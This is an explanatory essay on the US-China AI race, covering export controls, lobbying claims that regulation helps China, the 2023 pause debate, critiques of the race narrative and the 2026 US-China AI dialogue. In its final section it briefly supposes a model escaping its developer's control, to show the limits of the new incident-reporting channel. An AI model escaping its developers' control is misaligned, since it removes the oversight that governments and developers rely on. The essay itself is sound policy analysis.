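China has the same number of chips in every row, but the American lead shrinks from nearly three years to six months if Beijing can pool them. Pooling the American firms' chips would restore the longer lead, which helps explain why people who believe Beijing commands its AI companies are drawn to similar control in the United States. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recounts.

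A badly run project would be less of a threat. If the Chinese project lost 30% of its 100 units of computing power to poor management, it would have the equivalent of 70 units, and the American lead would be a year.

The two countries could sign a treaty that limits every project to 50 units. If Beijing controls a single project, it would give up half its computing power and the Americans would give up more, leaving the two sides equal. The treaty would remove the one foreign competitor close enough to make an American laboratory hurry. But the United States would have to either trust a government with a strong motive to cheat or be able to find a hidden project.

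With five rival firms on each side, the treaty would at first require no cuts from the Chinese firms, which have only 20 units each, while each American firm would give up 90. The Americans would still lead by about 1.3 years. But in this case, most of the pressure on each American firm comes from four other American firms of the same size. Congress could relieve much of that pressure with a domestic law, and the treaty would mainly stop Chinese firms from overtaking the Americans while the Americans held back. It could do so only if Beijing can forbid its firms to exceed the limit.

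The best Chinese models trail American ones by months, which looks most like the first row, but Beijing has not pooled the country's chips. Chinese companies still set their own chip budgets. They can follow closely with far less computing power because they learn from American research and from the answers of American models. The illustration leaves these factors out.

### The export controls of October 2022

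On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. It said China was using advanced computing to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military planning, and to carry out surveillance and other human rights abuses. It also cited military-civil fusion in the rule.

Until then, the United States had mainly blocked sales to named companies and to military users. The new rule covered the whole country, so Alibaba needed a licence just like an army laboratory. Gregory Allen, by then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explained at the time that if China was deliberately mixing its civilian and military sectors, an American seller could keep chips from the army only by refusing every Chinese buyer.

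That argument assumes that the PLA can get chips from civilian buyers and that sellers can't tell when this will happen. There was decent evidence for both. Earlier that year, researchers at Georgetown's CSET had found that the PLA was buying American-designed AI chips through Chinese intermediaries, which presumably wanted the business and didn't have to be compelled. Kania and Laskai's finding that few private firms did defence work is a fair objection to the policy, since it harmed many companies that had never dealt with the PLA. But it only weakly challenges the policy's logic, because the PLA needs just one willing intermediary to get chips.

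Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason three weeks earlier. He said in a speech that the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". This reason applies even if Alibaba never helps the army, as long as China is a rival whose companies add to its national strength. Beijing's power to steer those companies would be enough to ensure that they do.

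Some officials may also have been thinking about AGI, though it was not among the stated reasons for the controls. Transformer reports that the controls were driven partly by a belief that the first country to build AGI would gain irreversible dominance. It cites Wired reporting that traced them to a few officials, including Jason Matheny, who had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Matheny's career is only suggestive evidence of his reasons, and someone worried about AGI could also have believed the military case.

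In the illustration, the controls treated China as one competitor but could have helped make it one by giving Beijing more reason to merge rival firms. If the controls halved China's 100 units, each of its five firms would have 10 instead of 20. Merged, they would have 50, more than any one of them had before. There is no public sign that Beijing responded this way.

### "China will win"

American technology companies cited China to argue against regulation well before ChatGPT. When Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to Congress in April 2018, a photographer captured his notes, which included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) collected this and similar cases. Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, said in 2019 that Chinese companies were "not going to be broken up". In 2021 a lobby group for Amazon,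 Apple, Google and Facebook argued that a set of antitrust bills would undermine American technological leadership. The US Chamber of Commerce later made much the same argument against a federal privacy law.

All of them assumed that Beijing would let its companies grow unchecked. Sandberg's prediction was literally right, since regulators did not break up Alibaba or Tencent, but the crackdown began the following year. AI Now pointed out that the crackdown was awkward for American lobbyists. New privacy and data laws also made it hard to describe China as a place without rules. In an interview that the news site Protocol quoted in 2022, Eric Schmidt nevertheless said that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation".

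People who believed that Beijing commanded its firms had particular reason to doubt the argument that American AI rules would help China, because a government that can direct a company's research can also order it to be careful. To make that argument, they had to add that Beijing would choose speed over safety, which is a claim about its leaders' goals.

AI Now also noticed that advocates of the race were inconsistent when they contrasted American free enterprise with a "command and control" Chinese economy and then asked Washington for an industrial policy of its own.

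Sam Altman warned the Senate in May 2023 that regulation could help China, but his warning was mainly about how to regulate AI. At the same hearing, he asked Congress to create an agency that would license the most powerful models. He thought the rules should fall on leading companies such as his own and Google rather than on small ones.

The best-known reply came a month later from Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding in Foreign Affairs. According to CSET's summary, they thought the fear was overblown because Chinese developers were well behind and depended on American research. Their argument depended on the size of the gap, not on who controlled the Chinese firms. It was persuasive in 2023 but would be much less so now.

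Lobbyists kept using the argument after 2023. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned in 2024 that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Supporters of a ban on state AI laws made similar claims. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, quoted them in a critique of the race metaphor.

### The dispute over a pause

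On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter that called on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause voluntarily. It did not explain how to get China to take part, but it named human cloning and the editing of inherited genes as technologies the world had managed to restrain.

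Many critics of a pause replied that China would carry on. Schmidt told the Australian Financial Review in April that a six-month pause would "simply benefit China". John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said in May that America's potential adversaries would not stop if America did. The investor Bill Ackman compared a pause to delaying the Manhattan Project and letting the Nazis catch up. His comparison suggests a state project, but he described the threat as America's enemies building "their own OpenAI", which is a company.

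Others expected Beijing to restrain its laboratories without prompting. Ezra Klein wrote in the New York Times that April that China seemed "perfectly willing to cripple the development of general A.I." to concentrate on systems that served the state more reliably. This was a reasonable guess, since the Cyberspace Administration had just published its draft rules for chatbots and the crackdown on internet firms was recent.

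The final rules that July partly supported both sides. Companies had to wait for permission to release their chatbots, but the softened rules let them keep training new models, which the open letter had asked laboratories to stop doing. Klein was right that Beijing would accept some delay for political control, but that motive differs from fear of powerful AI and led to different rules.

Schmidt's objection also looks weaker given the estimates of the time. If Chinese laboratories were two years behind, a six-month American pause would have left them at least 18 months behind, and perhaps further, because they relied so much on copying American work. His objection would have been stronger against a longer or repeated pause.

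Two writers went beyond the question of a six-month delay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in Time magazine that the letter asked for too little. He wanted governments to shut down all large training runs worldwide and track every powerful chip sold, with no exceptions for militaries. His plan would fail unless Beijing could reliably forbid such work. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the field's future, argued in the same magazine that AI was not an arms race. She compared it to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person who sprints could drown everyone. Her argument depends little on whether Beijing controls its companies, and much more on whether Beijing believes the danger is real.

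### Did the race story misread China?

From 2025, several researchers argued that Americans had misunderstood what China wanted. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thought American actors had constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. He called it a "dangerous fiction" that could become true if both governments acted on it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar critique, which concluded that the real race to AGI was mostly among US-based companies. This view is close to the second row of the illustration.

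Transformer's article cites China's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, as evidence of Chinese priorities. The initiative is about spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The article also cites the five-year plan released in March 2026, which mentions general AI only as something to "explore", and the economic planning commission's comparison of AI to the steam engine and electricity. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie told Transformer that the Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals within about five years.

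Official plans are good evidence of what Beijing tells its ministries and provinces to do, but weaker evidence about the companies. The same article reports that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. It also reports that Zhipu had raised only about 2 billion dollars, while Microsoft alone had put 13 billion into OpenAI, but a company can be serious about a goal and short of money. If Beijing only steers its companies, their ambitions matter as much as the official plans.

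Other critics disputed the idea that the race has a winner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubted that the first country to build AGI could completely dominate the others, and thought racing would make nuclear instability and other catastrophes more likely. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* observed that the leading model on one coding tool had changed nearly every month in 2025. Lawfare's critique pointed out that companies quickly copy one another's advances. Frequent changes in the leading model are good evidence about today's products, but they don't settle what would happen if one laboratory's AI began to improve itself much faster than its rivals' AI.

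The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) is among those who still believe in a race. He sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and another between two superpowers. On this view, America can be racing China even while OpenAI races Anthropic.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was more concerned about what Beijing might do later. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he expected the Party to "wake up" to AGI and put its resources into it. He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead, part of which it could use to work on safety. China's present plans only partly address this concern, because leaders can change them. It is more useful to ask how quickly Beijing could move from steering its companies to commanding them. It would have to merge rival laboratories, which outsiders would probably notice.

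*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes a different objection to Aschenbrenner, which is that his plan relied on two assumptions. It assumed that China would not attack while the United States pulled ahead, and that the American government would use its lead for safety. The government could gain a long lead and still rush AI development.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, tried to combine the two positions in a September 2026 essay. He called for slower AI development and continued restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, but he also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering", and the state newspaper Global Times called his essay a Cold War playbook, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). His position is coherent if Beijing can restrain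 Chinese AI companies but can't be trusted with a lead in AI. China would probably be reluctant to accept it, understandably, because it would get fewer chips.

### The talks of autumn 2026

Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the U.S. and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, while Donald Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents. The White House said both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese government's version of the agreement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still called it AI.

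The channel requires each government to find out what goes wrong inside its companies. Beijing can demand that information, although a company may try to hide an embarrassing accident and local officials may help it. Washington has weaker tools. President Biden's 2023 order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it is also unclear which incidents count or what each side must tell the other. If a Chinese model escaped its developer's control, Beijing could know about it and still decide that it did not have to tell Washington.

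The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). They did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The next day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

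The military understanding depends very little on government control of companies, because each leader commands his own armed forces. An agreement to limit the training of powerful models would work only if both governments could stop their own laboratories and each believed that the other could and would. Before 2024, Americans mostly asked whether Beijing would keep such a promise. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask the same about Washington, where a company can challenge an order in court, as Anthropic did, and the next president can revoke it.
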